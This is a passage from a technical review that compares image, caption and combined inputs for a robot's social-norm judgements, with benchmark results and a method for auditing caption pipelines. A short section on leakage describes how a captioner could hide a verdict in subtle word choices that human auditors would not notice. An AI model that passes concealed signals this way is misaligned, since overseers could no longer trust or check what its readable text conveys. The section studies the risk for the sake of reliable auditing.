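These errors are hard to interpret because copying other people is sometimes right. The team therefore wrote 1,000 new questions about photographs in which copying would be wrong, such as one of a baseball game where someone else is already batting. GPT-5.4 answered 66.1% correctly, and one person who answered 200 of the questions got 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right response was to watch or wait, but 50.9% when it was to act. In the corridor, a VLM that sees a nurse walk between the two people might recommend that the robot do the same.

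Jung and colleagues did not test captions, so their scores leave open whether captions still lag behind video on EgoNormia.

They also took EgoNormia's answers as given. For *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the answer key, and the reviewers often disagreed with it, mainly because its answers gave too little weight to immediate safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the keyed answer is to rake up the clippings, but the reviewers thought the person should carry on mowing the current strip. Small differences between models on EgoNormia may therefore mean little. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 27-point gap is harder to dismiss, because the model answered the same questions, with the same key, in both conditions.

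### Do models fail at seeing or at judging?

Rezaei and colleagues report that more than 70% of the models' errors on EgoNormia came from normative reasoning and fewer than 25% from perception. If that is right, a better camera or captioner would fix only a minority of the errors.

They got these figures by reading the chains of thought that models wrote on 100 questions, but a model's written reasoning may not be faithful. It may also be incomplete. If a VLM writes only "The robot should wait, to be polite" about the two people on their phones, a reader would probably classify that as a poor judgment about norms, although the model may never have detected the phones.

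The categories are also debatable. Rezaei and colleagues count misinterpreting the situation as a normative failure, but if a system mistakes two people on their phones for people talking to each other, an engineer would want to fix that by improving the system's perception.

A more direct test is to give a model all the relevant facts in words and see whether it still fails. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) does this with SNIC, a set of 9,000 short written scenes. In each scene, someone makes an ambiguous request to a helper, such as "hand me the mug" when clean and dirty mugs are nearby. The model has to use a norm to infer which object the speaker means. In this example, it should choose a clean mug if the speaker is cooking and a dirty one if the speaker is cleaning up.

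| Model | Scene description | Plus a formal version of the scene | Plus a list of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the twelve in the experiment were small. The text gave them every relevant fact, so they didn't have to perceive anything, yet the best score from the description alone was 57%. Restating the scene in a formal language that removed any ambiguity about the objects barely helped GPT-4.1, but listing the norms brought its score close to perfect. Both a pipeline with a flawless captioner and an end-to-end model with flawless vision could therefore still get norms wrong.

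However, the low scores are partly due to ambiguous requests. Abrams and colleagues first showed 120 scenes to people and kept the 51 in which the intended object got the most votes or tied for the most. Software then generated the 9,000 scenes from those. Even in the 51, the share of people who picked only the intended object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. The list of norms therefore both reminded the models of norms they had failed to apply and indicated which of several reasonable readings the testers had in mind.

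An engineer can use both effects. A hospital's managers can write a rule that the robot should not pass between people in conversation unless it is carrying something urgent, and the engineer can put that rule in the prompt of either design. The model then has to judge only whether the hospital's norms apply, without also having to infer what they are.

Li and colleagues' results on newer VLMs are also slight evidence that judgment is the weaker step. They had 12 models watch short clips, propose actions, and state the facts and reasons behind them. They then scored each part from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched a human-reviewed answer. GPT-5.2, the best of the 12, scored 0.42 for facts and 0.37 for actions, while Qwen3-VL-30B scored 0.40 and 0.28. But when three people each proposed one action per clip for 30 of the clips, their actions scored only 0.26 on average. Many scenes allow several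 reasonable actions, so a low action score doesn't mean that the model chose badly.

### Stories, comic strips and generated pictures

In Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison of short stories with comic strips, GPT-4o scored 98.75% on the stories and 92.5% on the strips. With eight questions about each of 30 stories, it got 3 answers wrong on the stories and 18 wrong on the strips. The five models averaged 95.3% on text and 83.6% on the strips. The weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 92% on text and 76.7% on the strips.

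These results are weak evidence that captions work better than images, partly because the models had to retell each strip before answering. Many of the questions are about events, such as whether anyone scolded the person who broke the norm, and can be answered without judging what is acceptable. The strips could also be unclear. Two outside checkers, who each reviewed the strips for one norm, matched the researchers' answers 95.8% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-4o did across all five norms. The models had particular trouble with strips in which a bystander praised someone for following a norm, perhaps because a drawing has to show praise through gesture and expression.

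In the newest direct comparison, *NormViz* (September 2026), Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 3,272 pairs of images that differ in one culturally important detail. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the word for it sounds like the word for death, whereas three has no special meaning. The model is told the country and classifies each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right.

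| Model | Pairs right from images | Pairs right from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 32.7 |

Eleven of the twelve models in this comparison did better when a written description replaced the image. The exception was a model with about 1 billion parameters, which did badly with either input.

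As in NormLens, most of the scenes began as text. GPT-4o turned written norms into detailed scene descriptions, and image generators produced 65% of the pairs from such descriptions. Another 28% came from editing a generated image according to written instructions, and only 7% are ordinary photographs. A description written to generate a plate with four fish will mention the four fish, while a robot's captioner might just write "a decorated plate". To the extent that the models read descriptions written to generate the images, their scores show how well a pipeline could do with a nearly perfect captioner rather than a real one.

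The same figures test the claim about errors better than reading chains of thought does, because they come from changing the model's input. GPT-5.2 got 77.3% of the pairs wrong when given images and 54.7% wrong when given descriptions, so switching to text removed about 29% of its failures. For Gemini 3 Flash, it removed 21%. Most failures remained even when the models did not have to interpret a picture, which roughly fits Rezaei and colleagues' estimate.

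That agreement may be partly a coincidence. NormViz covers customs from 16 countries, including some that a model may never have learned, so models should fail from lack of knowledge more often there than in a hospital corridor. Some of the remaining failures could come from details missing from the descriptions.

Training can improve how well a model judges norms from images. Yerukola and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 64,000 generated images with explanations of the behaviour they showed, and its score on images rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, above that of Gemini 3 Flash without this training. GPT-5.2 still scored far higher when it worked from descriptions.

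### Why the results point in opposite directions

An obvious explanation for the reversal between 2023 and 2025 is that VLMs improved. In NormLens, the strongest reasoner, GPT-4, received only text, and the models that received images were much weaker. By the time of EgoNormia, GPT-4o and the Gemini models could take images and reason roughly as well as the leading text-only models of 2023, so using a strong reasoner no longer required captions.

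That explains why captions lost their advantage, but not why GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer still, did better with descriptions in NormViz. If progress in VLMs were the whole story, images should have won there as well. The origin of the scenes accounts for more of the pattern:

| Test | How the scenes began | Same model in both conditions | Higher scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormLens, 2023 | Text, then a matching photograph | No | Captions, with a strong reasoner |
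| EgoNormia, 2025 | First-person video | Yes, for most models | Video, when choosing the best action |
| Comic strips, 2026 | Text, then a drawing | Yes | Stories |
| NormViz, 2026 | Mostly text, then a generated image | Yes | Descriptions |

When a scene is first written as text, the writer has already chosen the details that matter, so a picture made from it can at best convey the same information. A captioner working from footage has to choose those details without knowing what the question will be. EgoNormia is the only one of the four tests in which text had this disadvantage, and the only one in which text generally did worse.

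Even in EgoNormia, the answer options came from text. A model drafted the right action from a machine-written description of the clip. It drafted the wrong actions by changing the description, for instance by giving the camera wearer a different role, and writing what would be appropriate in the changed situation. People who had watched the clip checked the results and sometimes rewrote them. If this process helped either captions or video, it should have helped captions, which makes video's lead on the main task more convincing.

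The tests also require different degrees of precision. In NormLens, the fact that a man is driving is enough to rule out reading a book. In EgoNormia, all five options can sound reasonable without exact information about what is happening at that moment, and a description of several seconds of video can more easily omit that information than a caption of one photograph.

EgoNormia is the test most like a delivery robot's situation, because the robot also works from camera footage, and whether it may pass between two people can depend on a small visual detail. With an old, general-purpose captioner like Gemini 1.5 Flash, the pipeline will probably do worse than a single multimodal model when the robot has to choose between reasonable actions. How much worse it would do today is uncertain, because none of these experiments combined real footage, captions focused on the relevant details, and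 a leading reasoning model from 2026.

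## Giving the model both image and caption

Giving the judging model both the image and a caption could work better than either design alone, because the caption directs the model to what matters and the image keeps details that the caption omits. In the corridor, the caption "Each person is looking down at a phone" would draw the model's attention to the phones, while the image would still show a third person walking up to join them.

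Adding a caption to the image can make a real model do worse, because models sometimes rely on a wrong caption over a correct image. A perfect model could ignore a useless caption, so it would never do worse for having one.

### NormAct: reaching a goal and keeping a norm

NormAct, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, a robot can reach an ordinary goal while either keeping or breaking a norm that its instructions don't mention. For example, to reach a bin across the road, the robot can use the crossing or walk straight over. The team checked that the robot can reach the goal in every scene without breaking the norm.

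The planner is a VLM that receives a first-person picture, a copy of it with the objects numbered, the goal and a list of possible actions. It then writes a sequence of actions for the simulator to carry out, and has up to three rounds to finish. Only the actions count towards the score, so a planner that mentions politeness but cuts into the queue still fails.

Without any hint about norms, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, kept the norm in 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. When the prompt stated the norm, they kept it in 63.8% of trials and reached the goal while keeping it in 50.6%. The models could therefore often follow a norm when it was stated, but usually didn't apply it unprompted.

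These averages hide large differences between tasks. Without a hint, no planner put a mop back after using it or washed a used bowl. Both norms call for extra work after the robot has reached its goal, so a planner that stops there will break them however good its vision is. In the task closest to the corridor, the robot is lost and has to ask for directions near people who are talking, while someone else is free. The planners kept the norm against interrupting in 68.7% of these trials. Stating the rule raised this to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they kept the norm and also asked someone for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%, so in half the trials they obeyed the rule but did not get help.

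### What the added text contained

Zhao and colleagues then kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied the text beside the picture.

| Text added to the picture and goal | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved general norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
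| Description and candidate norm from a small VLM | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Human-written scene description | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The stated rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The human-written description tripled norm compliance without stating a rule, and was nearly as effective as stating one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners need help finding the relevant evidence in a scene more than they need general knowledge of norms.

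However, the people who wrote the descriptions had already done part of the norm recognition. They wrote one short text for each task, knowing which norm it tested. The text for the task about asking directions describes some people in conversation and another person nearby who seems available, which leaves the planner little to work out. The text for the task about private rooms tells the planner to consider whether it should enter, which nearly states the norm. A captioner describing a corridor without being told what matters would probably help much less.

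NormAct also gave the planner the picture in every condition, so it did not test a pipeline in which the planner works from text alone. Gemini 3 Pro might have done as well with only the description, or it might have needed the picture to act on the description.

Part of the gain in compliance came from robots that failed at their task. With the description, Gemini 3 Pro kept the norm but missed the goal in 16.9% of trials, up from 2.1% without it. Some scoring rules make it easy to keep the norm without reaching the goal. In one task, the robot wants a toy bear but another person is in the way, and a robot that never goes near the bear counts as having kept the norm. The last column of the table is therefore a better measure of how useful the text was. By that measure, the small VLM's text came within about 4 points of the human description.

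The poor result for retrieved norms is weak evidence against giving a robot general rules, because software picked the five norms from a collection of more than 150,000 and nobody checked whether they fitted the scene. The stated rule is also knowledge about norms, and it helped most.

### The small model that wrote the cues

The small VLM, NormPredictor, is closer to what a builder could put on a robot. Zhao and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-VL-2B on 1,100 generated images, 100 for each of the eleven tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote a two-sentence target text from each image and the applicable norm, and people then screened the texts. In the benchmark, NormPredictor received only the image and the goal. It wrote a short description with a candidate norm, and Gemini 3 Pro planned from that text and the image.

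The training images differed from the test scenes, but the eleven norms were the same. NormPredictor therefore only had to recognise which of a few familiar situations a scene showed, and its results don't show how it would handle a norm it had not trained on. Even so, it identified the right norm in just 67.3% of scenes, with accuracy ranging from 34% for queues to 100% for offering an elderly person a seat.

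A correct cue from NormPredictor did not guarantee a good plan. NormPredictor was right about private rooms in 94% of scenes, but the planner, Gemini 3 Pro, followed that norm and reached the goal in only 16%. In the task about asking for directions, NormPredictor was right in 50% of scenes, and the planner followed the norm and reached the goal in 74%.

To check whether NormPredictor was using the image, Zhao and colleagues hid it from NormPredictor but not from the planner. The share of trials in which the planner did both fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, and the share in which it reached the goal fell from 74.2% to 31.6%. The image clearly mattered, but part of the drop may have come from NormPredictor writing poor text because the input was unfamiliar. It had trained on images without goals, and now it was given a goal without an image. Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal far less often with this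 text than with none, even though it had the full image both times.

### When text works better without the image

Unlike NormAct, NormViz tested text both with and without the image. When Yerukola and colleagues added a description to each image, GPT-5.2 got 37.8% of pairs right, 15.1 points more than from the image alone but 7.5 points fewer than from the description alone. Gemini 3 Flash got 32.7%, about midway between its scores for each input alone. All twelve models did better with both inputs than with the image alone, but all except the smallest did even better with the description alone.

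Image generators had produced most of the pictures from such descriptions, so the pictures could add little to the text. They could also contradict it slightly, because the team kept images that annotators rated as only a partial match. A camera image of a real corridor would more often contain something important that was missing from the caption.

*Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with captions that the model wrote itself. The tasks used pictures of everyday objects, such as chairs and boats, each in one of four positions on a plain background. Some questions were about an object's position or kind. Others required the model to remember an object across several pictures or to combine several comparisons. In separate conversations, the model first captioned each picture with the kinds and positions of the objects. It then answered from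 the captions alone or from the pictures, each followed by its caption.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tested in 2025 | Pictures | Own captions instead | Pictures and own captions | True captions instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of an object | 44.3% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| Kind of object | 83.7% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Remembering a position | 42.2% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 89.6% |
| Hardest combined tasks about position | 29.3% | 46.7% | 36.5% | 61.3% |

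The model's captions included positions that it failed to use when it answered from the pictures. Giving it both captions and pictures recovered only part of the gain from captions alone, and on tasks about kinds of object, the model did worse than with pictures alone. Weng and colleagues suggest that the pictures interfere with the model's reasoning or exceed what it can attend to. The combined input beat captions alone in two of the twelve groups of tasks, both complex tasks about kinds of object, but only by about 1 and 4 points.

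Larger models also did better when they answered from their own captions. GPT-4o's scores rose by 7 to 27 points on the groups of tasks about position, but changed by −7 to +2 points on those about kinds of object. Weng and colleagues tested only the 7-billion-parameter model with pictures and captions together, so current large models may handle the combination better.

These tasks also suited captions unusually well. The captioning prompt asked for the only two facts the questions could be about, and "top left" fully describes one of four positions. The ways two people can stand and look at each other don't fit in such a short list. For a robot, the experiment is a good reason to compare the combined input with the image alone and the caption alone, because the combination can give a worse result than the caption alone.

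A model can also write its description and its verdict in a single response. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) uses a three-stage prompt that asks the model to report only what the image shows, work out the situation, and then apply social conventions. On M3CoT, a test of reasoning from images and text, this raised GPT-5.2's score only from 80.0% to 80.5% compared with answering directly. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 68.3%, so the main benefit of the three stages was avoiding that drop.

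### Captions used only in training

Another way to combine image and caption is to use the caption during training but not on the robot. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, CapPO, in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*. It is based on the idea that a model which reads an image correctly should give much the same answer from the image as from a good caption of it.

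Before training, a large VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes a caption for each image with the question in view. The smaller model in training then writes several answers from the image and earns a reward for correct ones. CapPO also computes how probable each word of an answer would be if the same model had the caption instead of the image. Let π(o | x, q) be the probability of answer o given the image, and π(o | c, q) its probability given the caption c. Training reduces the difference between them:

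L_cap = average of D_KL( π(o | x, q) ‖ π(o | c, q) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. CapPO also uses this divergence to change how strongly each answer affects training. If D is an answer's divergence, standardised against the other answers to the same question, and A is its advantage as in RAPID, the weight is

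w = exp(−β · D · sign(A)), with β = 0.1

within fixed limits. A correct answer whose divergence is one standard deviation above average gets a weight of about 0.90, and a wrong answer with the same divergence gets 1.11. The model thus learns a little less from answers that were right but did not fit the caption, which may have been lucky.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way raised its average from 44.8% to 50.8% on five mathematical tests and from 59.5% to 61.9% on five general ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning without captions produced more than half of each gain, reaching 48.3% and 61.0%, and the captions added the other 2.5 and 0.9 points. When the 7B model wrote the training captions itself, they still added 2.4 and 0.2 points, so the method doesn't depend on a much stronger captioner.

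Tu and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify the errors on one of the mathematical tests. Misperceptions fell from about 158 of the original model's 308 errors (51.3%) to about 121 of 264 (45.8%) after CapPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the share of misperceptions almost unchanged.

This approach is appealing for a robot because it needs no captioner at run time, so no wrong caption can mislead the model then. But about 80% of the training questions were mathematical, and the reward, like RAPID's, needs a clear right answer. Training captions that omit gaze could also push the model towards ignoring it, because the method encourages the model to give the same answer from the image as from the caption. A builder would need training captions that include the cues the norms depend on.

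### When the caption is wrong

Giving the model a caption with the image creates a risk that an end-to-end model doesn't have. Suppose the two people in the corridor are talking, but the caption says they are on their phones. The model may follow the caption even though the image shows that it is wrong.

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) added false descriptions to questions about everyday photographs. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 28.7%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 85.5% to 50.8%. The strongest models of the time lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o's fell from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. True descriptions raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy to 92.3%, so having the model ignore all text would avoid the problem but also lose this benefit.

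Some models favour the image over the text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), several models, including LLaVA-OneVision, kept reporting the image's content even when prompted to report the caption's.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that covers both kinds of behaviour. They gave four small VLMs texts and images that supported different answers, and degraded each by replacing words or blurring the picture. A simple rule predicted most of the variation in the models' preferences:

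s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here s is the log odds that the model prefers the text's answer to the image's. The evidence from the text alone is e_T, the evidence from the image alone is e_V, and the model weights them by β_T and β_V. The model's preference with neither text nor image is π₀. Evidence for the image's answer has a negative sign.

In the corridor, the false caption supports "drive through" and the image supports "wait". Suppose the model has no prior preference, the caption alone gives e_T = 3, and the distant faces give e_V = −1.5. Even if the model gives text 0.6 times the weight of images, s = 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3, and it chooses "drive through" with 57% probability. If a close-up of the faces strengthens the visual evidence to −2.5, s falls to −0.7 and the probability drops to 33%.

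The weight of 0.6 is realistic, since Barua and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted text 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as images. But clear text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as clear images, because the answer was written in the text, while the model had to interpret the picture. A model can therefore weight images more heavily and still follow the text.

This is a problem for a robot because a caption has the most influence when the image is unclear, which is also when a captioner working from that image is more likely to be wrong. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in counting, where models corrected a wrong number in the prompt less often when the image contained more objects. A model could likewise be less likely to correct a wrong caption of a busy corridor.

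The rule also treats text and image as independent evidence. This was reasonable for Barua and colleagues because their false texts did not come from the models' own reading of the images. But if one VLM writes the caption and then judges from both caption and image, the caption and its reading of the image share the same mistakes. A VLM that mistakes head direction for gaze may write "They are looking at each other" and then treat the image as confirmation, becoming more confident but no more accurate.

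### Describing the scene before reading the text

A robot gets some text from outside, such as a note in the building's map that people in this corridor are usually waiting for a lift. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested whether models handle such text better if they describe the image first. They used 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each paired with a false text describing what one would normally expect. In the staged version, the model described the image without seeing the text, then weighed that description against the text in a second call.

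| Model, tested in April and May 2026 | Image only | Image and false text together | Description first, then false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 fell to 7.9% when given the false text with the image, but it was the only one of the six models tested that did worse this way than with the image alone. The others may have improved because the prompt with the text also told them to prioritize the image. GPT-5.1's drop also depended on how the text was worded. It scored 68.0% when given both image and text on 100 of the pictures with new false texts written by GPT-4o.

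Describing the image first helped five of the six models. GPT-5.1 scored 84.2% when it described the image before seeing the false text, but 63.7% when the first call could read that text. Hiding the text from the first call had the opposite effect on Kimi-K2.5, lowering its score from 64.0% to 58.8%, so a builder has to test the order on the model the robot will use. The second call in Lai and Huang's method has no access to the image, so the staged version is really a pipeline with extra text.

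In Deng and colleagues' tests, telling LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 34.3% when the description was false. Training it on 1,000 examples, including some with true, false and irrelevant text, raised that accuracy to 71.3%, but lowered accuracy with true text from 92.3% to 87.6%. Another model, Phi-3.5, relied more on the text when it came before the image, so the order of the inputs is also worth checking.

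A realistic test should use captions that are mostly right, because a captioner rarely gets a whole scene wrong. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests models this way on scientific figures. It keeps about 70% of each caption correct and inserts two or three false claims about secondary details, then has the model describe the figure. The resistance score covers only the false claims that the model addresses, and is the share of them where it follows the image instead of the caption. For the corridor, a builder could keep the number of people, the distance and the clear path correct, and change only "looking at each other" to "looking at their phones".

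## Inspecting a pipeline: reading and editing the caption

A pipeline loses whatever its captioner leaves out, but an engineer can read everything its reasoner received from the camera. After a bad verdict, the engineer can open the record, change the caption and run the reasoner again. A useful record holds the camera frame, the caption, the reasoner's written reasoning and the verdict. It also needs the question, the prompts, and the versions and settings of both models, because nobody can repeat the run without them.

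The design gives one structural guarantee: the reasoner had no access to the image except through the caption. For a given question q and caption c, the image x makes no further difference to the probability of a verdict y:

p(y | q, c, x) = p(y | q, c)

Here, the caption includes everything the vision model writes for the reasoner, including replies to follow-up questions. The question must come from a source that hasn't seen the image. If a VLM looks at the corridor and writes "May the robot interrupt the two colleagues?", the reasoner gets information about the image from the question. The combined input doesn't guarantee that information from the image reaches the reasoner only through the caption.

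The reasoner's written account of how it used the caption may be unfaithful, so an audit should test how changing the caption affects the verdict.

### Auditing one verdict

Researchers have edited intermediate descriptions for years. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018) replaced images with text descriptions and used the text to detect failed predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built networks that predict human-readable concepts from an image, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. One of them graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. A radiologist who saw that a supposed bone spur was an artefact could correct it and get a new grade. When the team simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

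A pipeline allows the same kind of correction with sentences. Suppose the delivery robot drove between two people who were talking, and the stored caption reads: "(1) Two people stand in a hallway. (2) They are about a metre apart. (3) Each is looking down at a phone. (4) The path between them is clear." The audit has four steps:

1. Compare the caption with the stored frame. The engineer checks each sentence, then looks for anything relevant that no sentence mentions. In the frame, the two people are looking at each other and one holds a phone at her side, so sentence 3 is false.
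2. Correct the caption and rerun the reasoner. With "Each is looking at the other's face" as sentence 3, a change to "wait" would mean that correcting this error is enough to fix the verdict. If the verdict stays at "drive through", the reasoner probably has a fault as well.
3. Restore the original caption and delete one sentence at a time. For n sentences this takes n + 1 runs, one with the full caption and one for each deletion.
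4. Substitute a caption by a person who has seen the frame but not the verdict. If the reasoner now answers correctly, the fault lay in what the captioner saw or reported. If it still answers wrongly from an accurate and complete caption, the fault lies in judging.

The third step might give these results:

| Caption | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All four sentences | Drive through |
| Without sentence 1 | Drive through |
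| Without sentence 2 | Drive through |
| Without sentence 3 | Wait |
| Without sentence 4 | Drive through |

Here the verdict depends on the sentence about phones. Deleting one sentence at a time can miss a sentence that matters if another makes the same point. If the caption also contained "Neither is looking at the other", deleting either sentence would leave the other, and the verdict might not change. Deleting sentences in pairs would reveal this, but it would require n(n − 1)/2 more runs for a caption of n sentences, or ten for five sentences.

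Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, used a finer version of the deletion test. They had a VLM caption photographs of birds, flowers and other subjects, and trained a text classifier to identify the subject from the captions alone. To measure a phrase's importance, they erased it and recorded how far the classifier's score z for the right class fell:

Δ = max(0, z(c) − z(c without the phrase))

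A score can show an effect too small to change the verdict. An engineer who can read the reasoner's probabilities for "wait" and "drive through" can compare them the same way.

Cagliyan and colleagues also added one phrase typical of the correct class to each caption in the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. The captions clearly controlled the output, but the team chose each phrase based on the correct answer rather than the photograph. An auditor has to check every edit against the frame, because adding "they are having a private conversation" would probably produce "wait" whatever the frame shows.

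Whoever writes the human caption in the fourth step should not know which norm is at issue, or the caption may already contain the judgment. One swap is also weak evidence about the system as a whole. Han and colleagues found that human-written descriptions helped ChatGPT on some NormLens items and hurt it on others, so an engineer should repeat the swap over many scenes.

The caption is worth checking even when the verdict is correct. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined networks that had learned their concepts from VLMs instead of human experts. They found that the networks could give right answers from poor concepts, and that task accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality. A caption that wrongly describes the two people as hugging could still lead to the correct verdict, "wait", and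 without a check the error would stay hidden until it led to a wrong one.

### Repeating the runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same caption can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the reasoner answers "drive through" in 80% of runs and none of the four deletions changes that rate. If the engineer runs each deletion once, the chance that at least one run gives a different verdict is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The engineer would then probably blame a sentence that made no difference.

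Running each of the five versions 20 times takes 100 runs and shows how often each version produces a given verdict. If the true share is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 30% after a deletion would stand out, but a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance.

The captioner's output also varies, so the engineer should test it separately. Rerunning the reasoner on the stored caption tests only the reasoner. To test the captioner, the engineer has it describe the stored frame again, perhaps 20 times. If only one new caption describes the people as being on their phones, the original error was a rare slip. If 18 do, the fault is probably systematic.

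Cagliyan and colleagues reduced this variation by generating three or five captions per image, at different levels of randomness, and averaging the classifier's scores. A robot could do the same if it has time, but its record would have to include every caption.

### Information hidden in readable concepts

A readable intermediate step can carry information that its reader doesn't notice. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it most closely in concept bottleneck models.

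Koh and colleagues trained their networks in three ways. In independent training, the part that predicts the answer learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concepts that the first part predicts. In joint training, both parts learn together. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested all three on the knee x-rays, limiting each network to one of the ten findings. Predictions from the true value of a single finding had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades. Jointly trained networks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so they must have passed extra information about the x-ray through the value for that finding. Independently trained networks were about as accurate as predictions from the true values, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79.

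Separate training does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one network to score how likely a handwritten digit was to be a four and how likely it was to be a five, using pictures that contained neither. A second network, given only those two scores, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied with the shape of the digit, although a person would have read them all as "not a four" and "not a five".

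Rounding the scores to yes or no removes much of this hidden detail. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50% on two artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even yes-or-no concepts can leak information, because a modest number of them together can capture a lot about the input.

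Captions avoid the problem of unseen scores, since the record contains every word that reached the reasoner. Cagliyan and colleagues describe their text-only design as "leakage-free by construction", which is true in that no pixels reach the reasoner, but the choice of words can still convey more than their plain meaning. The corridor verdict needs only one bit, which a captioner could convey by writing "stand" for people in conversation and "are standing" for people on their phones. A reasoner trained on such captions could learn the pattern, and no reader would notice it. An off-the-shelf reasoner is unlikely to have learned the pattern, so the risk arises mainly when developers train one model on the other's output or reward.

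*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the standard training goal, which requires each part of the bottleneck to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else. The paper adds a penalty for information beyond the concept. A rough equivalent for captions would be software that rewrites them in a fixed vocabulary, so that every sentence about gaze has the same form.

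Leakage can also make the audit unreliable. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a person's correct edit may lower a leaky model's accuracy. This may happen because the edit overwrites hidden information the model relied on. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this by checking whether accuracy falls when true concepts replace the model's own predictions. A pipeline can be tested in the same way by replacing machine captions with accurate human ones across many scenes. A fall in accuracy would suggest either that the reasoner was using something besides the stated facts or that the human writers had left some facts out.

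### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A network restricted to 22 bird attributes identified the species 47.6% of the time. Another, with the same attributes and 500 more unlabelled values, reached 73.3%. The two networks predicted the attributes about equally well. On average, 4.3 of the five values with the most weight for each species were the same in both networks.

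The leaky network also improved when someone corrected its attributes. This depended on its training, which had rewarded right answers after such corrections. Some leaky networks trained without that reward hardly responded to edits.

The argument applies to robots, because no caption lists everything that could matter in a corridor. Cagliyan and colleagues' results show how a text-only channel can reduce accuracy. Their system identified 76.9% of the birds, compared with 86.7% for a concept model that used image features, although the two also had different vision models. A builder might therefore accept the combined input for better verdicts, but the audit would then be much less informative. As Koh and colleagues point out, nobody can change one concept in isolation when the answer also depends directly on the image. If the engineer edited "phone" to "face" in a combined-input system,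 an unchanged verdict would be hard to interpret, because it could still depend on the unedited image.

### When the wording settles the verdict

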